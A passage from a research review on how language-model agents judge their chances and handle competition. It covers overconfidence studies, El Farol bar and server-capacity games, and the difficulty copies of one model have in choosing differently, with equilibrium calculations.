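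Xu and colleagues call this overplacement towards experts, but their measure is positive when a model overrates the *other* person. Overplacement usually means ranking oneself too high. All three models did this against laymen but ranked themselves too low against experts. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also ranked themselves too high against the random person, while Claude 3 Sonnet was roughly right.

These characters are a poor substitute for real rivals, because a model playing a "layman" still has all its own knowledge. Suppose a model predicts that it will answer seven questions correctly and answers six. Playing a layman, it predicts four and again answers six. Its forecasts seem to put it three questions ahead of a layman who actually gets the same score. But a real layman might have answered only three correctly, and then the predicted lead would be right. The lower forecast might also be part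 of the role, since a layman probably would sound less sure.

In the experiment, the models' confidence varied less with the difficulty of the questions than people's does. The same model can also be overconfident or underconfident depending on how the researchers ask. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% when it gave its answers and confidence together, but only 31% of its answers were right. When it estimated its score without answering, its estimate was 25% and its actual score was 36%.

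### Real opponents

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested how models rate their chances against real opponents. Ten models debated policy motions in pairs. After writing an opening speech, but before seeing the opponent's, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average was 72.9%, but it should have been 50% because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%.

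Models that debated a copy of themselves, and knew their opponent was equally capable, still gave themselves a 64.1% chance of winning on average. When the models were told that the chance was 50%, the average fell to 50.0%. Models can therefore use the correct odds when given them, but this result doesn't show that they can work out the odds themselves. Confidence also rose during the debates, reaching 83.3% by the closing speeches when the opponents were different models. Reading the other side's arguments seems to have made both sides more confident of winning.

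The debaters resemble the trivia players in Windschitl and colleagues' study, who were too optimistic about their chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. Language models write fluent policy speeches easily, so they may have been overconfident because the task was easy for them rather than because they generally rate themselves above others. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a contest that is hard for models.

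In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models answer questions about long passages. They then paired right answers with wrong ones from different models, and had each model judge the pairs that included its own answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, but its true win rate was 66%. Weaker models underrated themselves, often preferring the other model's answer when their own was correct.

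These models judged answers that were already finished, whereas an entrant has to forecast how it will compare before anyone has done the work. Part of DeepSeek-V3's error may also arise because it misreads a passage when answering, misreads it again when judging, and so counts a loss as a win.

*Blind Spots* reports the opposite for weaker models, finding that small models overestimated themselves the most. In one terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for six models answering multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models were more overconfident, and so were models answering questions about rare languages such as COBOL. But the paper's correlation tables seem to show overestimation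 rising with performance, and they give the same figures for the comparison across languages as for the comparison across models, so its numbers deserve little weight. It also measured models' confidence in their answers, not how they expected to rank among competitors.

The two patterns are compatible because a weak model may defer to a rival's answer when it is shown one and still be overconfident when it is shown only the task. Entrants usually decide without seeing their rivals' answers.

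### Why self-forecasts say little about rank

A model's forecast about itself may reflect very little that is specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, predict their own results on nine evaluations, including one that tested how well they answered questions in different academic subjects. Even when a model had seen the exact questions, its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.43 with its real scores. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves had a higher correlation with those scores, at 0.62, and the other models' actual scores had the highest, at 0.83.

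Models mostly do poorly on the same subjects, and when asked about themselves they seem to describe AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models predicted higher scores for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". A model's forecast therefore carries some information about how hard a task is, with a small bias in the model's own favor, but almost no information about whether the model is better at the task than its rivals.

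### Which way the errors push entry

If success depends only on an agent's own work, these errors mostly lead to too many attempts, though caution can offset them, as it did for some of the contractors. If earnings depend on rank, overplacement matters more, but the evidence on it is thinner. The debate results suggest that agents would enter too often. Suppose two copies of a model can each pay $60 to enter a debate with a $100 prize. If each believes it has a 64% chance of winning, entry looks worth $64, so both enter and together lose $20. If they knew the odds were even, both would stay out. But weaker models that underrate themselves after seeing a rival's work might enter too rarely.

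Agents could crowd into the same contest even if they judge difficulty accurately. If models agree about which problems are easy, an agent that chooses the most promising one is likely to meet other agents there. An accurate forecast of whether it can solve the problem may therefore be a poor guide to whether entering is worthwhile.

None of these studies includes rivals who also decide whether to enter. The contractors had no competitors, and Prasad and Nguyen assigned every debater an opponent. An agent with perfectly calibrated confidence could still expect too few entrants, or overlook that its rivals also entered because they were confident.

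## Language models in entry and capacity games

No published experiment appears to have tested language models in the market-entry game, with or without ranking by skill, or to have repeated Camerer and Lovallo's experiment with models in place of people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and finds none on all-pay auctions or Tullock contests, in which losers don't get back what they spent trying to win.

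The closest experiments use capacity games, in which agents decide whether to use something that has room for only some of them. Unlike the studies of self-confidence, these games include rivals who make the same decision at the same time. They don't rank agents by skill, so they can't reveal overplacement or reference-group neglect, but they can reveal the other errors, which are expecting too few rivals, ignoring rivals, and acting exactly as rivals do.

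### The El Farol bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known capacity game in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the usual version, going to the bar is better than staying home if at most 60% of the town goes, and worse if more do. Everyone decides separately, knowing only how many people came in previous weeks.

As in the market-entry game, a forecast that everyone shares and acts on will prove wrong. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that Arthur's simulated agents each had several rules of thumb. One rule might predict the same attendance as last week and another the opposite, and the agent followed whichever had worked best recently. Attendance hovered near the threshold but never settled, because a few quiet weeks made more of the rules recommend going. This depended on the agents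 having different rules, since with a single rule and the same information they would all have gone or all stayed home.

Unlike in the market-entry game, an additional entrant costs the others nothing until attendance passes the threshold.

When language models first played the bar game, some went to the bar too rarely. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of a model play for twenty rounds. A copy that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six copies went and 0 otherwise, while a copy that stayed home always scored 5. Going is therefore worthwhile if there is a better than even chance that at most five of the other nine go. In the symmetric equilibrium, each copy goes with a probability of about 0.61, close to the 0.6 that Huang and colleagues used as their target.

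GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B stayed home too often, scoring only 23 and 20.5 out of 100 for keeping attendance near capacity, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.7. GPT-3.5 went about half the time even when the researchers changed the capacity, so its good scores probably had little to do with reasoning about the crowd. Agents that stayed home did not learn how many had gone, which made excessive caution hard for them to correct.

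Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had a similar problem with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They set the capacity at 70% and presented the bar as the desirable default, to prevent what they call a "home-herding collapse". Their agents were therefore willing to enter partly because of the wording.

### Three or four agents at the bar

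Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report the opposite problem. Each of their 43 runs had three or four agents, a capacity of one or two, and 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the number of players and the capacity, but not that the other players were language models. They usually saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds.

An agent that went to the bar gained a point if attendance was within capacity and lost a point if it wasn't. The payoffs were reversed for an agent that stayed home. Agents were instructed to win as many points as possible. Each had one of six personalities. The neutral one added nothing to the prompt, and the others made the agent cautious, contrarian, optimistic, pessimistic or inclined to expect recent trends to continue.

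With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those expected if each agent entered at random with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. Random entry would overload the bar in 31.25% of rounds in this setting, and in 25.9% with three agents and a capacity of one. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents increase the rate of failure, and that language models often do worse than coin flips.

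### What self-interested players would do

If each player enters at random with probability C/N, average demand equals capacity, which makes this rule a sensible target for someone running a power grid. But the game's equilibrium shows that a player who wants points should not follow it.

Suppose every other agent goes with probability p, and call the number of others who go K. Going wins if K is at most C − 1. Staying home wins if K is at least C + 1. If K is exactly C, the agent loses either way, because going pushes the bar over capacity and staying leaves it exactly full. In the symmetric equilibrium, going and staying must be equally likely to win:

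P(K ≤ C − 1) = P(K ≥ C + 1)

With three agents and a capacity of one, this becomes (1 − p)² = p², so p is 0.5. The overload rate, the share of rounds in which at least two agents go, is then 50%.

With four agents and a capacity of two, it becomes

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which simplifies to p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.65. Three or four agents go with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which is about 57%.

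| How agents decide | Overload, three agents and capacity one | Overload, four agents and capacity two |
|---|---|---|
| At random with probability C/N | 25.9% | 31.25% |
| With the probability that earns the group most points | 50% | 31.25% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 50% | 57% |
| Smaller models | – | 53.8% |
| Larger models | 25% to 89%, depending on personality | 72.5% |

The smaller models overloaded the bar about as often as self-interested players would in equilibrium, and only the larger models clearly exceeded that rate. If the larger models' choices were independent, an overload rate of 72.5% would mean that each agent went about 74% of the time, rather than the equilibrium 65%. An agent facing three such opponents would win 41% of rounds by staying home and only 17% by going, so going that often would be a mistake. But overload also rises when agents tend to enter in the same rounds,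 and we can't tell from the overload rate alone which of these happened.

Equilibrium overload is so high in this game because staying home has an uncertain payoff. If staying home always paid zero, the equilibrium probability of entry for four agents would be 0.5 and the overload rate would be 31.25%, the same as with random entry. A safe payoff may also help explain why GPT-4 Turbo stayed home so often in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, where staying home guaranteed half of the top payoff.

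In some settings, the scoring rule even rewards choices that overload the bar every round. With three agents and a capacity of two, staying home can never win, because the other two can't overload the bar alone. Each agent should therefore always go, and if all three do, the bar is always over capacity. Mori and Johnson describe three agents that went every round and never found room as their most extreme cases of self-defeating behaviour. Always going was a mistake with a capacity of one but correct with a capacity of two.

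With four agents and a capacity of two, it is also an equilibrium for the same three agents to go every time while the fourth stays home. If one of the three stayed home instead, the bar would be exactly full and that agent would lose, so none of them can gain by switching. Even constant overcrowding therefore doesn't prove that the agents misjudged their rivals.

### How far to trust the difference between models

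Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in more than model size. The number of agents, the capacity, the personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied, and the overload rates have no confidence intervals. The newest models tested date from 2025.

Personality alone could make a large difference to how often agents overloaded the bar. When three agents using the larger model and sharing a personality competed for one place, cautious agents overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The optimists' prompt included the sentence "You expect the bar won't be too crowded", so they were following an instruction when they underestimated their rivals. Mori and Johnson did not test a group of only neutral agents, which would have been the best test of the models' own tendencies.

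They also sorted 154 agents into three behavioural types and called them tribes, though the agents could not communicate or identify one another. Agents of the largest type, almost half of the total, went to the bar in 84.5% of rounds on average. In some runs, the software reversed 15% of decisions at random, so an agent that always chose to go would have gone in about 85% of rounds. Many agents of this type may therefore have chosen to go every time, as an agent that ignored its rivals would.

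Another reported average is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. Mori and Johnson placed 19 of the 20 agents from their four-player experiments with the larger model in a type with 42 members, who helped overload the bar in only 20.6% of rounds on average. The bar has room for two, so it is overloaded only when at least three of the four agents go. At an overload rate of 72.5%, the 20 agents must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds on average. The average for the whole type would then be at least 24%, even if its other 23 members never took part in one. Either the two results come from different runs or at least one is wrong.

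*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) follows up with seven agents based on much older and smaller models, such as GPT-2. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, populations of different models that adapted over time overloaded the resource more than simpler populations did, and when capacity was above that level, they overloaded it less. This is weak evidence about competition neglect, because the models did not decide whether to enter. Each one predicted the next number in a series of attendance figures, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of entering. In the simplest population, agents entered at random with probability C/N.

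### Agents that went for the company

Agents can also overcrowd a bar because they tend to join crowds. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, message nearby agents, and save a short memory. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt described the bar and told agents inside whether it was comfortable, but gave no goal, payoff, crowding threshold or number of agents.

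Most agents went to the bar, and attendance settled slightly above the comfort threshold of 12 in all ten runs. This is excess entry relative to that threshold, but there is no equilibrium to compare it with because the agents had no payoffs.

The agents responded to crowding. Those inside the bar stayed 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents that had been inside longest were more likely to stay. One agent repeatedly went outside to make room for others.

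Takata and colleagues also found that agents outside the bar stayed put 81.2% of the time when it was crowded and 39.0% of the time when it wasn't. They interpreted this as waiting for space. But agents outside received no information about crowding and could not exchange messages with anyone inside. Unless agents that had left told them about it, the difference probably reflects timing. The bar was empty at the start, when many agents were still walking towards it, and crowded later, when those still outside had often formed their own groups.

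The agents' messages suggest that they put up with the crowd because they treated the bar as a place to socialize. One wrote, "Heading towards El Farol Bar, anyone else joining me?", and others inside wrote about keeping up the positive energy despite the crowd. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, agents mostly went in separately instead of gathering first, and "together" was much less prominent in their messages. GPT-4o had presumably learned from its training text that people go to bars to be with others.

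This differs from competition neglect, because a café owner who forgets about rivals would still prefer not to have them, whereas these agents invited others along. Using the El Farol story to study competition is therefore risky, since a model may respond to the idea of a bar as well as to the payoffs. An experiment about charging points or market stalls would avoid this problem.

### Current models and a choice of two servers

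More recent models also crowd together in a less sociable setting. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to finish before a deadline and chose between two simulated computer servers. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones succeeded. Agents could also wait, but waiting in the last round meant missing the deadline, so the real decision was which server to enter.

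In the main test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record of a successful request to A, which showed that it was working again. If all nine chose A, each would have a two-thirds chance of success, and an agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that in the symmetric equilibrium, each agent would choose A with probability 0.81 and the group would finish 7.3 jobs on average.

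| Model | Requests to A, out of 216 decisions | Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 (the other 4 were refusals) | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | about a third | 4.88 |

Four of the five models chose A far more often than the equilibrium predicts. Gemini made a different mistake, sending most of its requests to the smaller server.

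The agents in this test did not know that exactly nine of them remained, so they might have expected less competition. Ezaki and colleagues checked this by telling Luna and Haiku the number. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's average didn't change, because its requests to A rose from 71% to 92% with one layout of the status report and fell from 100% to 80% with another. Uncertainty about the number of rivals was evidently not the main cause of the crowding for these two models. But an agent also needs to predict where its rivals will go, which it can't do from their number alone. Identical agents may also all choose A because each slightly prefers it, a problem that arises generally in one-shot games between copies.

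### Forgetting rivals or misjudging them

Camerer and Lovallo could rule out poor forecasts as an explanation because they asked players to predict the number of entrants. None of the experiments in which language models made their own choices appears to have asked for such predictions, so the best available evidence is how the agents responded to information about rivals and what reasons they gave.

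Agents do respond to what their rivals have done, but in one experiment each acted as if the others would not respond to the same evidence. In a simpler version of the server game, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 copies of Luna two working servers and showed them how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, which had room for six. The ten that failed to get a place saw that B was idle and all moved there, although it had room for only two. The remaining eight then all went back to A.

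The reasoning that Mori and Johnson describe has a similar flaw. In their example, an agent reasons that the bar was empty for the last two rounds and so will probably be empty again. The agent forecasts its rivals' attendance but doesn't consider that they have seen the same two quiet rounds and may draw the same conclusion. Mori and Johnson suggest that contrarian agents made a related mistake after a busy spell, when each went because it expected the others to stay away.

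The clearest record of agents' reasons comes from a traffic game, in which agents again choose between two options instead of deciding whether to enter. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents split fairly evenly and trips took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, about 96% of agents chose the same road and trips took 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone could have saved 69 minutes, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

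These agents did consider their rivals. In one run, 89% of the 2,750 reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching roads or causing congestion. They seem to have expected the others to follow the tip and overlooked that the others had read the warning too. In the market-entry game, the same mistake could lead to too little entry if every agent stays out because it expects the others to enter.

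The 89% figure probably overstates how often agents would think of rivals unprompted, because the instructions told them to consider how others might react and the warning gave them a forecast to repeat. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its choice. But the agents' behaviour changed as soon as the warning appeared, which would not have happened if they had ignored other drivers altogether. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

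## Copies of one model that need to choose differently

The drivers in the traffic game thought about one another and still took the same road. Thinking carefully about rivals can't prevent agents from making the same choice if they all reason the same way. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in games where two players win by giving different answers. These games resemble choosing which market to enter, but most have no capacity limit and no option to stay out.

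### How often two copies collide

Suppose two people each ask a copy of the same model where to open a café. The town has four districts, and each can support one new café. The model recommends the centre 70% of the time and the station, the university and the harbour 10% of the time each. The copies answer independently, so the probability that both recommend the centre is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. For each of the other three districts, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Their agreement rate, the share of cases in which two independent agents give the same answer, is therefore 0.49 + 3 × 0.01, or 52%.

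In general, if a model gives its n possible answers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, two copies with the same prompt agree at the rate

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so one of these probabilities is 1 and the model always makes the same choice as its copy. The rate of matching choices is lowest when all n answers are equally likely. It is then 1/n, or 25% for the four districts.

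Now suppose each copy correctly predicts that the other favours the centre by default, so it switches to recommending the harbour 70% of the time and each of the other districts 10% of the time. Both copies have taken their rival into account, but their agreement rate is still 52% because they have replaced one shared favourite with another. Thinking about a rival helps only if it spreads the choices out.

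Even perfectly spread choices often collide. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N agents draw independently from the same distribution over K options, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If two cafés each choose one of four districts independently and at random, they end up in different districts 75% of the time. With four cafés, each gets its own district only 9% of the time, although agreeing on an order of choosing would make this happen every time. Entry decisions are harder because there are only two options. If a market has room for one entrant and two copies independently enter with the same probability, exactly one of them enters at most half the time.

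### Sixteen models and 301 people

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often players gave the same answer to twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a month or a positive number. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In another, players were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, and in a third, for giving a different one. The players were 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. Each person answered all twelve questions under one condition and could win a $1 bonus. Each model answered every question 50 times under every condition, in separate conversations. The models were told that their partner was another language model, and their prompts mentioned an unspecified reward.

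| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Average over all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the rewards in the right direction, but when copies of a model would gain by giving different answers, they still gave the same answer almost seven times as often as two people did.

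The reward probably accounts for less of the fall in agreement from 58% to 27% than it appears to in the table, because only the prompts with rewards also told models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the free-choice condition, using the 14 models that were still available, agreement between copies fell to 45%. Copies of the same 14 models agreed 26% of the time when they were rewarded for differing.

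People did better partly because they were so different to begin with. They were also close to the best possible result. If players chose evenly from a list of 100 answers, or from all the letters or months when the question asked for one, they would agree about 2% of the time.

When copies were rewarded for choosing differently, agreement between them ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The ten models that reason step by step before answering averaged 17%, while the other six averaged 44%, or 34% without Gemma. Reasoning seems to help, though the two groups also differ in other ways. All sixteen models date from 2025 or earlier.

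### Right reasons, same answers

The models often wrote down a sensible strategy and then gave the same answer anyway. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the reasoning in each response. When the models were rewarded for giving different answers, the most common strategies were to choose something obscure and to avoid even the obscure answers that a partner might think of. The share of responses with this kind of reasoning was 68 percentage points higher than in the free-choice condition, but agreement was only 31 points lower.

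The question about months shows that models can reason well and still fail to choose differently. Across all the models, the most common answer was January (23%) in the free-choice condition and September (30%) when the models were rewarded for differing. The models avoided the obvious month, but many chose the same less obvious one, like the copies that left the centre for the harbour.

The models also seem to have considered their partners. They answered 1 in 6% of responses when any positive number would do, but in 79% when they were rewarded for matching their partner's answer. A model that ignored its partner would have had no reason to change its answer.

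Telling the models more about their partner had little effect on how often they agreed. When Ballestero and colleagues described the partner as a person using "an identical copy of you", the models wrote more and discussed randomising more often, but agreement in the differing condition fell by only 2 percentage points. When they described the partner simply as another person, agreement rose by about 1 point.

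Models can also overestimate how well they will coordinate with a copy. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light for free, or pay to reveal the animal. Because the players have never agreed on what the light means, paying is the safe choice. GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time when it had no information about its partner's identity, but only about 5% of the time when it knew its partner was an identical instance. Otherwise, it turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so the signal gave its partner no information. This game rewards a shared convention rather than different choices, but it is another case where knowing about a copy didn't lead to a better choice. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) points out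 that Hayler and colleagues used an older generation of models.

### Why the choices bunch together

The models could list plenty of valid answers. Ballestero and colleagues asked the 14 available models for 100 answers to each question, or all of them for letters and months, and most of the lists were nearly complete. They then asked each model to pick one item from its list uniformly at random. Copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, less than half as often as when they were only trying to differ, but still far more often than the 2% expected if every item were equally likely to be picked.

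Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, also reduced agreement between copies. But even at the highest setting, models were worse than people at making different choices, and the added randomness made them worse at making the same choice when they needed to match.

Newer models have the same trouble with randomness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose once between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 responses, when following the instructions would have produced about 166.

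In the market-entry game with twelve players and a capacity of six, each player enters with probability 0.45 in the symmetric equilibrium. Foster didn't test 0.45 itself, but these models would probably turn it into a firm decision to stay out, leaving the market empty. In the bar game with four agents and two places, where the equilibrium probability is 0.65, they would probably all go.

When the instructions called for equal probabilities, Gemini's choice depended on the order of the list. It chose the letter named in the instructions 35% of the time when that letter came first and 67% of the time when it came second. The average was 51%, close to an even split, but two copies given the same list would choose the same letter more often than that average suggests.

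Showing the models their own earlier choices helped them meet an overall target of one half, but they tended to alternate rather than randomise. Five of the six switched letters in at least 80% of consecutive decisions. Two copies that start with the same letter and then alternate will make the same choice every time.

Giving the models a random number generator mostly solved this problem, reducing the average gap between the stated probabilities and the models' choices from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that capable models can also come close to stated probabilities without a tool, by writing a random string and using a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. This works for copies only if the software picks each word with some randomness, since otherwise both copies would write the same string.

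### What makes copies differ

Pairing different models reduced agreement more than anything Ballestero and colleagues told a single model about its partner. Agreement averaged 8% across all pairs of models, though pairs that often agreed in the free-choice condition also tended to agree more often when rewarded for choosing differently.

The researchers also assigned models the age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education of real participants. These personas made the models' agreement rates more like people's, but copies with different personas still made the same choice more often than people did, evidently because details such as job and age don't much change which answers a model picks as unusual. Across all pairs of models, personas didn't improve results when models were rewarded for choosing differently, and they made matching harder.

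Giving the two copies different tasks worked better. When one copy tried to differ and the other picked at random from a list, they agreed only 4% of the time. One good randomiser is enough, because an agent that chooses evenly among n answers matches its partner with probability 1/n, whatever the partner does. An agent could therefore limit its risk of matching a rival without predicting the rival's choice, as long as the options are equally good, which is rarely true of markets.

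Yuan and colleagues tested an even smaller difference by labelling one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the leader and another the follower. The two copies had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. They chose at the same time without communicating, and if both chose the same target, neither got it. With only these labels and an ordinary prompt, pairs finished 41% of the time. When each copy also had to predict the other's move before choosing, pairs finished 73% of the time, even though only about 30% of the predictions were right.

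Success rose to 99% when a prompt told the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that fitted their role. The gain depended on the agents having different labels. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents the same description, success fell to between 1% and 13%, depending on the temperature. Calling them A0 and A1 raised it back to at least 93%.

With the ordinary prompt, success also rose from 41% to 95% when one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, because each agent tended to choose the first target on its own list. Copies that receive different information may therefore avoid each other by accident.

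Models occasionally find a use for labels on their own. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad et al., 2025) placed agents in a ring and had each repeatedly choose one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. Identical agents that follow the same fixed rule all switch together forever. In a small trial, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the lowest number should switch while the others kept their colours.

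The agents in both experiments shared a goal. Competitors might not accept a rule so easily, because a firm whose label means it should stay out has an incentive to ignore the label.

### Thirteen models facing copies of themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on games in which players look after their own payoffs. They told each model that it was playing against copies of itself, without communication or repeated rounds. In the two-player games, each copy saw a payoff table with two to ten actions and stated a probability for each action. The researchers calculated the expected payoff from those probabilities, so the models didn't have to randomise their choices themselves.

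They scored the players' combined payoff, a, against three benchmarks: N, the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O, the best possible outcome, and W, the worst. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is lower

An equilibrium result therefore scores 0, a perfect one scores 1 and the worst possible one scores −1.

The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, usually beat the equilibrium. Gemini reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, including anti-coordination. Several smaller open models, including the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, scored above 0 in games that reward matching but below −0.5 in anti-coordination.

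To see what these scores mean, consider an anti-coordination game with two actions, in which each player gets 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The best combined payoff is 2 and the worst is 0. If both copies choose the first action with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so their expected combined payoff is

4p(1 − p)

This is at most 1, when p is one half. But one half is also the symmetric equilibrium, so identical copies that randomise independently can never score above 0. A score of −0.5 corresponds to a combined payoff of 0.5, so the copies match 75% of the time, and each must have put about 85% probability on the same action. These models could have reached 0 by stating equal probabilities, so an inability to randomise doesn't explain their failure.

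A score as high as 0.86 in this simple game would mean that the copies chose differently 93% of the time, which is impossible unless something distinguishes them. Unequal payoffs can raise the maximum score for indistinguishable copies, but not to 1. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying the copies "as Players 1 and 2", yet their discussion refers to agents without a player number that could break the tie. Judging by the scores, the hosted models seem to have had such a cue, perhaps the number itself or their position in the payoff table. If so, they can use a role to divide up the options, which is valuable but different from coordinating without one. The open models would then have failed even with a cue available.

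Results were much weaker in games between two teams of two or three agents each. Only the open models played these games, because of cost. The most relevant was a congestion game, in which both teams earn less as the load on a shared resource grows. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, but eight of the other nine models scored below 0. With three actions, those two also scored slightly below 0. Each game had only eight or nine trials.

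### The best that identical copies can do

Copies might do better if each treated its own decision as evidence of what the others will do. This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause another's, but some models use it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When told that their partner was 100% similar to them, six of the nine models always cooperated. In Chicken, an anti-coordination game in which both players get the worst result if neither gives way, similarity scores affected choices mostly when the scores were low.

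Kundu and colleagues show that exact copies that reason this way should use whichever strategy pays each of them the most when all of them use it. In the market-entry game with twelve players and a capacity of six, if everyone enters with probability p, each player's average gain over staying out is

p × h(5 − 11p)

where h is the amount that each additional entrant takes from the others. The gain is zero at the equilibrium probability of 5/11 and highest at half that, 5/22, or about 0.23. The twelve copies would then gain 6.8h between them, compared with nothing in equilibrium. They still couldn't reach the 9h that they would gain if exactly three of them entered every time, because sometimes too many would enter and sometimes too few. Closing that gap requires something that tells the copies apart.

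### Ignoring rivals and failing to differ from them

Agents can overcrowd a market because they ignore their rivals and choose as they would if they had none. Copies of one model can also overcrowd it when they do take their rivals into account, because they all change their choices in the same way.

Most of the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested took their partner into account but failed to choose differently. Their answers changed when the reward changed, and their reasoning mentioned what a partner might choose. Gemma 3 27B seems more likely to have ignored its partner. Its copies agreed 92% of the time when choosing freely, 92% when rewarded for matching and 93% when rewarded for differing, and it wrote almost no reasoning. But it may have largely ignored the instructions.

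Neglecting competitors and making the same choice as other copies need different remedies. Telling an agent how many rivals it has could correct neglect, but copies that receive the same number may all respond in the same way. Copies can use private random numbers to make different choices, though an agent that ignores its rivals has no reason to do so.

Choices alone don't always show which failure occurred. For example, in another of Foster's experiments, two players each chose one of two actions. One player won the larger prizes when their actions matched, and the other won them when their actions differed. When Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one action, that player's equilibrium strategy remained an even split, because the second player could respond by avoiding that action. But when that prize was largest, all six models chose the action at least 95% of the time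 in the first player's role, as 96% of people had in an earlier experiment.

Gemma 4 31B seems to have considered its competitor before making these choices, even though they look like neglect. In all 16 of its responses that Foster read, it had worked out the equilibrium probabilities before choosing a single action. In one, it wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one", and chose the action with the large prize. In another version of the experiment, Gemma could use a random number generator. It did so in 98% of decisions when the two actions had equal prizes, but in only 7% when one prize was larger.

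## Language models in auctions and contests

In many auctions, rivals matter because of what they know as well as what they do, which was all that mattered in the games so far. A bidder can correctly predict how many rivals it has and how much they will bid, and still lose money because it doesn't consider what those bids reveal.

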